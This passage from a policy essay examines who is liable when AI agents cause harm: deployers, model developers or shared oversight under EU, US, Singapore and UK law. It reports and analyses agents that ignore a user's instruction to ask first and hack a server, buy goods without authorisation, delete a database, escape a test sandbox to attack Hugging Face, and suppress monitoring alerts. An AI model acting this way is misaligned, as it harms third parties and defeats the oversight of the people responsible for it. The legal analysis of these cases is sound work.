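Workday relies on something like the deployer view in its filings. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer turns on and configures the disputed features, and that the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. The Mobley plaintiffs allege that a common component discriminates regardless of the customer's settings. The dispute resembles the two versions of Lior's hiring example, in which liability depends on whether the customer or the designer chose the criteria.

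### What a small firm can do

Suppose a letting agency with four staff subscribes to an agent that answers tenants' messages and arranges repairs. It works well for months. Then the company that sells it switches to a newer model without telling customers, and the agent starts closing some urgent reports as duplicates. One of them is about a leaking tank, and the leak brings down the ceiling of the flat below.

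If the law treated the agency as the agent's employer, the agency would owe the neighbour compensation, even though it could not inspect or repair the model and did not know that an update had changed it. The same update may have given hundreds of other agencies the same fault. That weakens the third premise, because an insurer that covers many of these agencies could face all their claims at once.

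A negligence rule would be easier on the agency, which would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care. But Solicitors Journal questions what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour the deployer cannot really predict. If the agency did all that one could expect of a small business, the neighbour would have to sue a software company she had never heard of and prove that it was careless. Strict liability spares her that, but it treats careful and careless agencies alike.

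Defenders of the deployer view can reply that the agency could have stopped the agent from closing any report about water or gas until a member of staff had read it. The agency didn't need to understand neural networks to do this, just as an employer can limit what a clerk may sign without knowing how the clerk thinks. Workday's customers seem to make choices of this kind. According to Workday's filing, 112 employers had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not.

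The agency could also have chosen a supplier that promises to announce model changes, or bargained for such a promise. A large bank can refuse to sign until the supplier agrees to give notice, let the bank test the new version and keep the old one available during the test. A four-person agency usually has to accept the standard terms or go without. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and the smallest of them are unlikely to get the contract changed. Bargaining is also unrealistic if the subscription costs less than a lawyer's time, or if moving to a rival would mean rebuilding years of records. Choosing another supplier may not help if its product runs on the same model.

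The reply is therefore convincing about permissions but much less convincing about hidden changes to the model. Lior's approach would partly address those changes by making the software company a second principal if it knew about the fault and failed to correct it. The neighbour could then claim the full amount from either the software company, which is richer, or the agency, which would have to recover the money from the software company and might go bankrupt first.

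### Who pays for the midnight booking

Company Y built Alice's agent and sold it to her directly, so Y is the nearest thing to a deployer. Suppose Y had instead offered a concierge service with human staff, and an employee had broken into Z's servers to get Alice her class. The employee would have been doing the job Y gave him, with no purpose of his own, and a court could well have held Y liable even if Y had trained him properly.

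Under the deployer view, the result is the same for the agent. Y chose the agent's tools and could have restricted what it did when a document was unavailable. Y also earns money from such errands and can insure against the losses they cause. Z and the people whose data leaked would not have to prove that Y should have foreseen a break-in, a requirement that would be a serious obstacle to a negligence claim. Alice would owe them nothing, since she was Y's customer and not the agent's employer.

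Lior's test would also make Y liable, because Y was much better able than a sleeping customer to monitor and guide the agent. She would probably hold the developer liable too if it already knew that its model tended to break into systems and had not corrected that tendency. Under the no-fault proposal, liability would depend on who was running the model. If the developer hosted it, the developer might owe everything and Y nothing.

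Y also has some of the letting agency's problems, because it bought the model from a supplier and cannot retrain it. If Y is a small start-up, compensation claims could bankrupt it before it has paid everyone whose data leaked.

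## The view that the model developer should carry the main duty

Company Y could have given Alice's agent tighter permissions, but only the developer could retrain the model that broke into Z's servers. Some members of IMDA's group thought that developers had the most control over their models and should take the main precautions. Herbosch would also hold developers ultimately accountable for most of the harm that agents cause, although he would hold informed users accountable for unwise uses.

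### One repair for every customer

Training largely determines whether an agent stops, asks for help or looks for a workaround when a task goes wrong. Firms further down the chain can add instructions, but the model may ignore them, as Alice's did. Herbosch calls the developer the "least cost avoider", an economists' term for the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The developer chooses the training data and the safeguards, and can spread their cost over everyone who pays for the model. Models are also so opaque that other firms struggle even to find their faults.

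The developer can also test a model on thousands of staged tasks before anyone relies on it. After release, a developer that hosts its model can compare failures across customers. The letting agency whose agent closed the report of a leaking tank might think the error was a one-off, but the developer could find the same error at hundreds of agencies and fix it for all of them, or withdraw the model until it was fixed.

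Companies already make repairs of this kind. In December 2021 a mother in Colorado heard Amazon's Alexa suggest a dangerous prank with an electrical socket to her child. According to Haykel's report on policy towards AI agents, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), Amazon quickly sent out an update to block similar answers. Unplugging the speaker would have protected only the mother's own family.

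Haykel also describes a case in which an agent misused access that the user had given it. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs. Fowler had logged it in to his grocery account but had never authorised it to buy anything by itself. OpenAI had built a safeguard to stop Operator from taking irreversible actions without permission, but it failed. Fowler could have withheld his login, which would have made the agent less useful, but only OpenAI could repair the safeguard.

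IMDA's paper covers agents that businesses and consumers use now. It adds that control over agents built on frontier models, the most capable ones, may shift towards developers, but leaves this for further study. One plausible reason for the shift is that a more capable model takes over work that the system provider used to do. A provider might once have scripted each step of a booking, whereas a newer model plans the steps itself and may write its own tools. The agent's behaviour then depends more on the model's training and less on the provider's design.

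Britain has already moved responsibility in this direction for cars. According to a policy brief from the think tank interface, the Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. The parallel with AI agents is imperfect, because a self-driving car has a single task that its maker knows in advance.

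### Defects and warnings

Current law does not yet fully reflect this argument. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability for agents remain, especially for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants changes that would make AI companies answer for how their systems behave. These gaps matter especially in the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, so there may be no regulator to fall back on if the lawsuits fail.

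Negligence is the default basis for a claim, but the claimant must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care. In Singapore, that requires a sufficiently close relationship between the claimant and the developer. Z has never dealt with the company that trained Alice's model, and a duty to Z might amount to a duty to everyone. IMDA's group suggested that a duty could still be justified because companies intend their products for large-scale use and the public expects them to keep patching security flaws. It added that courts would have to limit this duty.

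Product liability avoids some of these difficulties. It also reaches the developer directly, whereas Yao's frolic rule begins by releasing the user. Lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect:

- A *manufacturing defect* is a flaw that enters during production, such as a crack in one bottle. The maker is strictly liable for it.
- A *design defect* affects every item. Courts commonly weigh the product's risks against its usefulness and ask whether the maker could reasonably have made it safer.
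- A *failure to warn* leaves buyers unaware of a danger that they could have avoided.

Herbosch expects courts to treat most AI errors as design defects, because the errors come from training, so developers would rarely be strictly liable, although some courts let a claimant infer a defect from the malfunction itself. He proposes treating poor training data as equivalent to a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable for it. This would help victims, but the comparison is strained. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a court can't compare a defective copy with a sound one, as it could with a cracked bottle and a sound one from the same factory. It would need some other standard for judging training data.

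A duty to warn suits developers better than it suits companies that sell to consumers, because many of a developer's customers are software firms. Y, for instance, could tighten its agent's permissions if it knew that the model sometimes ignores a request to ask first. IMDA's group wanted developers to disclose such tendencies, including how reliably a model seeks human confirmation. But general-purpose agents can go wrong in too many ways to list, and the developer can only warn of faults it has found. American courts also don't generally accept a warning in place of a safer design that was reasonably available.

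The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product is defective. A developer whose model goes into another firm's agent can be liable alongside that firm, as the manufacturer of a component.

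However, only individuals can claim under the directive, so PocketOS, the software firm whose database an agent deleted, could not have used it. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally, but not for purely financial loss or breaches of privacy.

### Control after the sale

Judges developed product liability for goods that the maker can do little about after the sale, so they normally ask whether a product was defective when it left the maker's hands. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor it, change it quickly or switch it off. The usual reason for ending the maker's responsibility at the sale therefore does not apply.

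Under the directive, manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still under their control. Control here includes being able to supply updates.

This liability arises after harm and does not require anyone to monitor. But a developer that may have to pay for a missing update needs to know which updates are missing, so it has to collect complaints, retest the model as people find new uses for it, and look for the same failure elsewhere. The developer also has less reason to avoid finding out about a fault, because ignorance is usually no defence under strict liability.

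American law has gone less far. Many states require a manufacturer that learns of a danger after the sale to warn its customers, but courts rarely require a recall unless a government agency has ordered one. One reason is that tracing and replacing thousands of units is very expensive. A developer can replace a hosted model without tracing its customers, although those who have built products on the old version may not welcome the change.

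### *Garcia* and the chatbot as a product

American courts have rarely had to decide what duties the makers of autonomous software have. According to Haykel, companies such as Tesla and Uber avoided liability in most cases over crashes involving their automated cars until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash.

People suing AI companies can take some encouragement from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations with AI companions on the Character.AI app. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed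 in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

As in the Workday case, the judge had to assume the allegations were true. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury has decided whether the app was defective. Other judges may follow or ignore the ruling.

It also helps less against a pure model developer than it first appears. Checking ages is the responsibility of the system provider, which builds the app. Character Technologies was both provider and developer, so Conway didn't have to separate the two roles. The claim against Google came closer to testing a pure developer's liability, because Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. A model's tendency to break into servers is harder to classify, since it is neither a missing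 feature of an app nor an idea that somebody expressed.

Other claimants are bringing similar claims. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the ten counts in a suit Florida's attorney general filed in June.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face was a clear recent failure of a developer's own oversight. Agents that OpenAI was testing in July escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

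California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. By OpenAI's account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI has also admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports his allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

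Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. He therefore doesn't have to prove that OpenAI owed a particular victim a duty of care. He wants the court to order an end to the practices, make the defendants surrender any profits from them, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. Unless the court counts very many violations, the orders to end the practices will matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

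OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit may show how closely a developer must watch agents it runs itself. It cannot settle how to divide the duty among developer, deployer and user, because OpenAI held all three roles in the tests. A case about a bank's agent would also involve the bank's permissions and the customer's request.

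The incident also weakens one part of the case for giving developers the main duty. OpenAI had access to everything its agents did and knew what it had asked them to do, yet an outsider noticed the attack first. A developer watching thousands of other firms' agents would have a much harder job. Supporters of developer oversight can answer that OpenAI could have done better. Bonta alleges that it broke its own internal policies, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his claim that it deliberately leaves out some safeguards when it tests models. If so, a stronger legal duty might have prevented the attack. But part of the difficulty is technical, and a legal duty can't make a monitor reliable if nobody yet knows how to build one. Boone reports that OpenAI had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable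 monitoring.

### What the developer cannot see

A developer that hosts a bank's agent can see the agent report a plumber to a fraud database, but it can't tell whether the plumber cheated anyone. Similarly, an agent that deletes ten thousand records may be doing what its user wanted or destroying a business. The developer could train the model to ask before any large deletion, but that would annoy every customer who routinely deletes records.

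Testing before release only partly makes up for this. IMDA's group points out that an agent also has a memory, tools and connections to outside systems, and that the model developer will not have tested how they all work together. Srinivasan (2026) cites a similar criticism of the EU's AI Act, that its division between providers and deployers leaves gaps when an agent behaves in ways its original design did not provide for.

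A developer that releases a model's weights loses most of its powers over the model, since it cannot monitor, correct or recall downloaded copies. Whoever runs a copy can also fine-tune it, and may remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, though a firm that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for that product.

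The developer still decides whether to publish the weights. Before doing so, it can test how the model behaves with its safeguards removed, and withhold the weights if the result is too dangerous. A duty to do this would be demanding but possible to meet. The developer could not monitor every copy after release, however, so requiring it to would effectively ban open weights. Firms that now run models on their own machines to keep their data private would then have to send that data to a developer.

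Hosting does not give the developer a full view either. Some business customers pay to have the developer not keep their prompts or the model's answers. The law could forbid this and require developers to inspect every run, but developers would then have access to patients' records, lawyers' confidential files and companies' unreleased plans. An automatic monitor that passes only suspicious runs to a person would reduce the intrusion, but that person would still read some innocent and very private material.

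Competition would suffer as well. Many developers sell their own agents, and a developer required to inspect its customers' runs would learn what its rivals' users want and which features work. It could then copy those features. Small developers might be unable to afford the monitoring, which would leave fewer companies selling models.

### A duty of loyalty

Nair (2026), in *Stanford HAI Proposes Fiduciary Duty for AI Agent Developers*, describes Stanford HAI's proposed duty of loyalty, which would require developers and deployers to act in users' best interests within the task a user delegates. They would have to identify, manage and disclose conflicts of interest. The proposal also includes identifiers for agents, a federal privacy law and mandatory reporting of harmful incidents.

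Nair objects that lawyers would need a precise definition of when software creates a fiduciary relationship, and that strict requirements might impose costs only the largest firms could bear. Starting with healthcare and finance, as Stanford HAI suggests, would ease both problems, since advisers in those fields already owe their clients special duties in many situations.

It is also unclear whom the developer should be loyal to. When a bank offers its customers an agent, the developer's customer is the bank, whose interests may conflict with those of the person using the agent. A developer that ranks the bank's instructions above the user's, as OpenAI's Model Spec does, might breach a duty of loyalty to the user whenever the two diverge.

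Loyalty to users also does not protect third parties. Alice's agent broke into Z's servers to get her what she wanted, and a more devoted agent might have done the same. The compulsory incident reports would contribute more to oversight, because a developer could learn from them about failures it could not see itself.

### The developer's bill for the midnight booking

On the developer-first view, the company that trained Alice's model should bear most of the cost. If the agent's written reasoning is accurate, a better prompt would probably not have helped, because the fault lay in how the model weighed an instruction against finishing the task. IMDA's group said the developer could reasonably have trained the model to follow users' instructions, built in safeguards against illegal acts, and told Y where either remained unreliable. The group also cautioned that a model's written reasoning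 does not always reflect why it acted.

Z would struggle to turn this into a successful claim. Even if everything had happened in Europe, the new directive would not help Z, which is a company, or the people who lost money to identity thieves. If Z sued in negligence, the developer would argue that nobody could have foreseen that booking a class would lead to a break-in. IMDA's group explains that the type of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but the way it came about does not. Z has a good case if the court defines the type of harm as financial loss. If the court defines it more narrowly, as damage from hacking, Z must show that the developer should have expected its model to hack. Records of escapes during the developer's own tests, like those California describes, would be valuable evidence, although the developer could reply that it had tested the model without the safeguards it added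 before release.

Alice would owe nothing, and Y would owe a smaller share for leaving the agent's permissions so wide. If the developer hosted the model, it would also have to find out whether other customers' agents had broken into systems, and retrain the model. If Y had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, the developer would be responsible only for its testing, its warnings and its decision to publish the model, and Y would have to watch the agent at midnight.

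## The view that each party should oversee what it controls

A fourth view is that each party should oversee the part it controls, because no single party could fully oversee an agent. Alice could not retrain the model, the letting agency could not see that an update had changed its agent, and a developer cannot tell from a bank's requests whether a plumber cheated anyone. IMDA's paper bases each actor's responsibility on its level of control, access to information and closeness to the end user.

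The developer has the most control over the model, while the user knows the most about the task. The developer is therefore responsible for general risks, such as a tendency to invent facts, and the people who chose a particular task are responsible for its risks. In the plumber's case, the developer would test whether the model makes up evidence, the system provider would build an approval step, and the bank would turn that step on for fraud reports. The customer would only have to describe the dispute honestly.

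Dividing oversight this way is fairer than asking one party to do everything, because each party has only duties it can perform. It also gives several people a chance to prevent the same false report.

### The midnight booking, actor by actor

IMDA's group applied the principle to Alice's case by listing what each actor controlled and could reasonably have done.

| Actor | Reasonable measures | What the group left open |
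|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions; build in safeguards against illegal or harmful acts; tell Y where these are unreliable | Whether its duty goes beyond general risks |
| Provider of the browser tool | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful | Whether it owed any safeguard, since the tool worked as designed |
| Company Y | Test whether the agent follows instructions or tends to act illegally; add safeguards if the results are poor; give users ways to oversee it; disclose remaining risks | How far its disclaimer limits its duty |
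| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first; monitor what it does | How much monitoring to expect from her |
| Cloud company Z | Take standard security measures | Whether it should also guard against agents in particular |
| People whose data leaked | None | Nothing |

The members disagreed most about the developer. Some would limit its duty to testing and safeguards for risks that arise in almost any use, including bias, data leaks and hostile prompts, because it cannot anticipate everything its customers will do. Others replied that the developer has the most control and should do more. Both sides were applying the same principle, so the principle alone does not determine how much of the work the developer should do.

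The group considered holding Alice to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", since Y sold the agent to the general public. Dividing users into finer categories might be unwieldy, although courts already expect different things of executive and non-executive directors. Members also doubted that Alice should have to watch constantly for unexpected behavior from an agent that can do almost anything on a computer.

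Z's position may change over time. A website that doesn't want agents can use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. As agents become common, courts may start to expect such precautions and award less compensation to companies that take none.

Some members also saw control as a reason to owe a duty of care to strangers such as Z. They argued that companies that decide where, when and how an agent operates ought to have its potential victims in mind. Others went further and said that everyone knows agents do unexpected things, so anyone who builds, sells or uses one has accepted that risk. This second argument fits badly with a view based on control, because it would make Alice and the browser company responsible for the break-in too, even if neither could have done anything about it.

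The group also disagreed about whether liability should require fault. Under one proposal, the developer, the system provider and any deployer would be jointly and severally liable without proof of fault, and would divide the damages according to how much control each had. Opponents feared unlimited claims, because harm from an agent can spread widely. A compromise would cap the damages or limit claims to victims within one or two steps of the agent. Z would be one step away, and the people whom thieves impersonated would be two steps away.

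### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, includes a version of this division. For "high-risk" systems, it gives separate duties to the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and to the deployer, which uses it.

Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting the Act's design requirements. These include Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The provider either builds in the necessary controls or tells the deployer which ones to set up.

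Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the provider supplies a stop button, for example, the deployer must find someone who knows when to use it. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and alert the provider.

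Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. For example, a shop owner who has a general-purpose assistant rank job applicants might take on all the provider's duties for a system she cannot retrain. The original provider must help her with information and technical access unless it clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms of use could therefore leave her without that help.

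People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the Act and have none of these duties. IMDA notes that this supports treating Alice as a user. The company that trains a general-purpose model has separate obligations, including giving technical documentation to firms that build on it.

All of this depends on whether an agent counts as high-risk. It does if it is part of a product that already needs a safety assessment. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives lifts and toys as examples. It also does if it serves a purpose on the Act's list, which includes recruitment, education, migration and access to essential services. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

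A tool like Workday's would normally be high-risk. Alice's agent would not, because booking a class is not on the list. The bank's agent probably wouldn't be either, since the list covers credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The Act classifies systems by their purpose rather than by how much they do alone, so it leaves out many of the agents that act most freely.

These duties also do not apply yet, because an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

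### Colorado and the AI AGENT bill

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, before the Act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law removes that duty.

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law covers automated systems that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, it relies on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

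Human review suits decisions that someone can reconsider, such as a rejected application. It would have done little for PocketOS after its agent deleted the database. Colorado still divides duties between developer and deployer, but many of them now involve explaining and recording decisions.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT bill would require large online platforms to open their services to agents that consumers choose, and would put duties on those agents' providers. Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. As of December 2026, it has not become law.

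The *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), gives the fullest account of the duties. The provider, meaning whoever operates or offers the agent, must take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent acts with ordinary prudence, follows the user's directions and keeps real-time records. The platform sets security standards and may shut out an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud. The user can withdraw the agent's authority at any time. Terms of service cannot waive the provider's duties, so a clause like Y's would not remove them.

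The draft also treats people who run an agent for themselves as providers. Andrew Bird, who set up his own agent to book pilates classes, would have had a provider's duties if the gym had been a large enough platform. Under the EU's rules, his duties would depend instead on whether his use was personal.

A company that only trains the model would have no oversight duties under the draft, which covers only platforms with more than 50 million American customers. In an analysis of the bill as introduced, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser, as Alice's did. The bill also doesn't allocate losses when an agent acts without authority. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) leaves the FTC to develop proposals for preventing harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake".

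### Who is in charge of a driverless car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility more precisely than any of these laws. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for whether the car continues to drive safely and legally. A person in the car who can take control is the "user-in-charge". If there is no such person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, including detecting and dealing with problems.

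The user-in-charge is not criminally responsible for how the car drives itself. The car may signal them to take over, but it must give them enough time to do so. If they don't respond in that time, they become responsible for the driving. They also keep ordinary duties unrelated to steering, such as insuring the car.

Under an earlier law, the insurer pays an injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to wait while companies argue about software.

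Alice was asleep during her midnight booking, so it resembles a journey with no user-in-charge. Such a journey on British roads would require a licensed operator, but no such requirement applies to agents, so Y could sell unattended errands without anyone overseeing them.

The comparison has limits. A car can usually stop safely, but an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave problems behind. Regulators also have to authorise self-driving cars before people can use them. The Act itself is still largely untested. In 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for full implementation.

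### Duties that change with autonomy

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) adapts the British approach for use with AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels according to how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and how much of the outside world they can reach. At levels 1 and 2, the user closely directs a narrow task and keeps most of the responsibility. Responsibility begins to shift away from the user at levels 3 and 4, and by level 5, where the agent works with very little human involvement, the developers carry most of it.

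The scale tracks the user's loss of control well but gives little detail about the companies. Interface groups everyone who builds the model or the software around it as "developers" and would often hold them jointly responsible. This makes it easier for victims to claim compensation, but the companies still have to decide who oversees what. Interface acknowledges that nobody has settled how to measure autonomy. It also argues that users should take care in choosing an agent, even at level 5, because no authority has approved these products as safe.

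Requiring approval for important actions is one of the checks that can keep an agent at level 4, and Alice had asked for this. The agent ignored her, so in practice she had no more control than the user of a level 5 agent. A court using the scale would have to consider whether the checks worked as well as whether they existed.

A different proposal keeps the duties fixed and makes each one more specific. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's digest, starts from the Learned Hand formula. Under this formula, a party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. If a hospital buys an AI system because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, the burden of having doctors check every result is practically infinite, so the hospital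 would not be negligent, however useless its oversight was.

Htin would replace the impossible task with steps that a court can verify. Deployers would have to design the human's role around what people can do. They might have a judge write down a view of a case before seeing the software's risk score. Similarly, a bank could ask a clerk to assess the evidence against a plumber before reading the agent's conclusion. Deployers would also have to train staff on staged failures.

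If nobody could explain a harm, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Developer and deployer would both monitor the system after release. Deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database, which could help reveal a mistake that forty banks share. Once a fault was recorded, other developers would have to protect their own models against it.

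The duties on deployers are more convincing than the defence for developers. Recognised standards mostly describe how a company should manage risk, so a developer could meet them and still release a model that breaks into servers. Htin's framework also assumes that a deployer has staff to monitor the agent, but no one at Y was overseeing Alice's run.

### Many careful parties and nobody watching

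Dividing a duty can leave part of it undone. The developer may assume the bank checks every fraud report, while the bank assumes the system provider monitors the agent and the provider assumes the model has safeguards. Nobody may then read the report about the plumber, even though each party can accurately describe its own precautions.

IMDA's list of measures has this gap throughout. The developer trains and discloses, and Y tests and builds controls. Alice was asleep, and only she is expected to monitor the agent while it runs.

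After the harm, it may be impossible to tell whose part failed. In Alice's case, the agent's behaviour could have come from its training, Y's design, her instructions or the interaction between these. Experts can inspect ordinary code, although that is expensive and the owner may keep it secret. For the part that a model learned from data, there is no fixed standard for how many examples would have been enough. Some members of IMDA's group thought courts could handle this as they handle other complicated accidents, by comparing the parties' faults. Others thought a claimant might never be able to identify what went wrong.

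Srinivasan describes a harder version, in which agents from several companies work on one task and choose one another as they go. Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's agent to find a hotel for five nights for €900 in total. That agent passes the job to a search company's agent, which hands the booking to a payment company's agent with the message "budget €900". The payment agent pays €900 a night, or €4,500 in total, which is consistent with the message it received. No human chose that combination of agents, and the travel company may not know that the payment agent was involved.

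Srinivasan argues that existing law fits such chains badly. The rules for component makers assume that someone selected the parts in advance. Respondeat superior requires a principal who authorised the work, and joint liability requires evidence of what each company contributed. She also criticises California's AB 316 for not specifying which of the companies loses the defence that the AI acted alone. That criticism seems weaker, since the law can bar all three from using it, although it doesn't determine how they should share the loss.

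### Making the chain visible

Srinivasan's main remedy is a compulsory record of every handoff between agents. It would identify the agent that acted, the company that built it, the instructions it received and what it produced. In the hotel case, such a record would show that the words "in total" disappeared between the first agent and the third. Some tools for this already exist. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for software records, has published conventions for tracing agents' actions, and the American standards agency NIST has begun work on agent identity. But Srinivasan finds no law that requires companies to use such tools.

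A record shows where an instruction changed, but often not why. It also prevents nothing unless a person or program reads it while the agents are still working. Still, the other remedies depend on it, and it is the one a legislature could most easily require now.

Mukherjee and Chang use the evidence to draw a causal graph. Each person, company and AI agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first influenced the second. A label on each arrow describes the influence, such as a design choice or a prompt. The court then decides how much each arrow matters by asking whether the act pushed the agent towards a harmful goal, whether the harm was foreseeable and whether reasonable safeguards were missing. The court follows the arrows back through the AI agents to people and companies.

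In the example of a market report that led to mass copying, the developer's arrow would be heavy if the developer had rewarded fast data collection above obeying the law and ignored warnings from its own tests. The user's arrow would be light if the user had innocently asked for a report, but heavy if the user had told the agent to get round a competitor's access restrictions.

Mukherjee and Chang also apply the method to an accident in October 2023, when a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi's software mistook the impact for a side collision, and the car dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The graph works well in this case because Cruise had designed the software and admitted the mistake in a safety recall. If three companies' agents had caused a loss and left no records, some arrows would be missing from the graph and the court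 could not weigh them. The graph can also make a judge's estimate look more exact than it is.

Disclosure down the chain could prevent some harm, and IMDA's group wanted it to be clearer and more standardised. It works for suppliers that a company chooses beforehand, but it helps much less when one agent picks another moments before using it, because no human has time to read the disclosure.

Warner's June draft would restrict such handoffs. An agent could not pass a user's authority to another company's agent without the user's express and specific permission, and the receiving agent would owe the same duties. The hotel guest would then at least know a payment company was involved. But a dozen handoffs for one trip would bring back the problem of users approving requests without reading them.

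When records are missing, courts could also presume facts against whoever should have kept them. IMDA's group suggested such presumptions to help users and outsiders, who rarely have access to a company's data. A firm could use good records to clear itself, and would have trouble blaming the other parties without them. A developer that deletes prompts because its customer asked it to would need an exception, and the duty to keep a record could then pass to the customer.

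The EU's new Product Liability Directive includes a related rule. According to Htin, courts must presume a causal link when an AI system is too complex for the victim to explain the harm. But the victim must first show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The rule would be little use to the hotel guest, since the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

Srinivasan suggests presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent bears the main responsibility. The developer could still blame another company, but would need evidence. Of Srinivasan's suggestions, this one best addresses the problem of everyone relying on someone else. In the hotel case, the developer of the travel company's agent would know before any booking that it was the likely defendant, so it would have to find out which other agents its own might call.

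A rule modelled on the British operator could do the same for runs with no user present. If Y let Alice's agent work while she slept, Y would have to detect and deal with problems until she woke up. It might pay for an automatic monitor, or make the agent stop if it could not open her document. Alice would still have to look after her card details and the developer would still have to train the model properly, but neither could reasonably expect the other to monitor the agent overnight.

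## Who is able to notice and stop a harmful action

A duty to oversee an agent is of little use if the party that holds it can't perform it. Making Y legally responsible for Alice's agent overnight would have protected Z only if Y could recognise the break-in and stop it in time. The other views depend on similar abilities. Users who must oversee their agents have to notice when one goes wrong, and a developer with the main duty has to pick out a harmful run among millions of ordinary ones.

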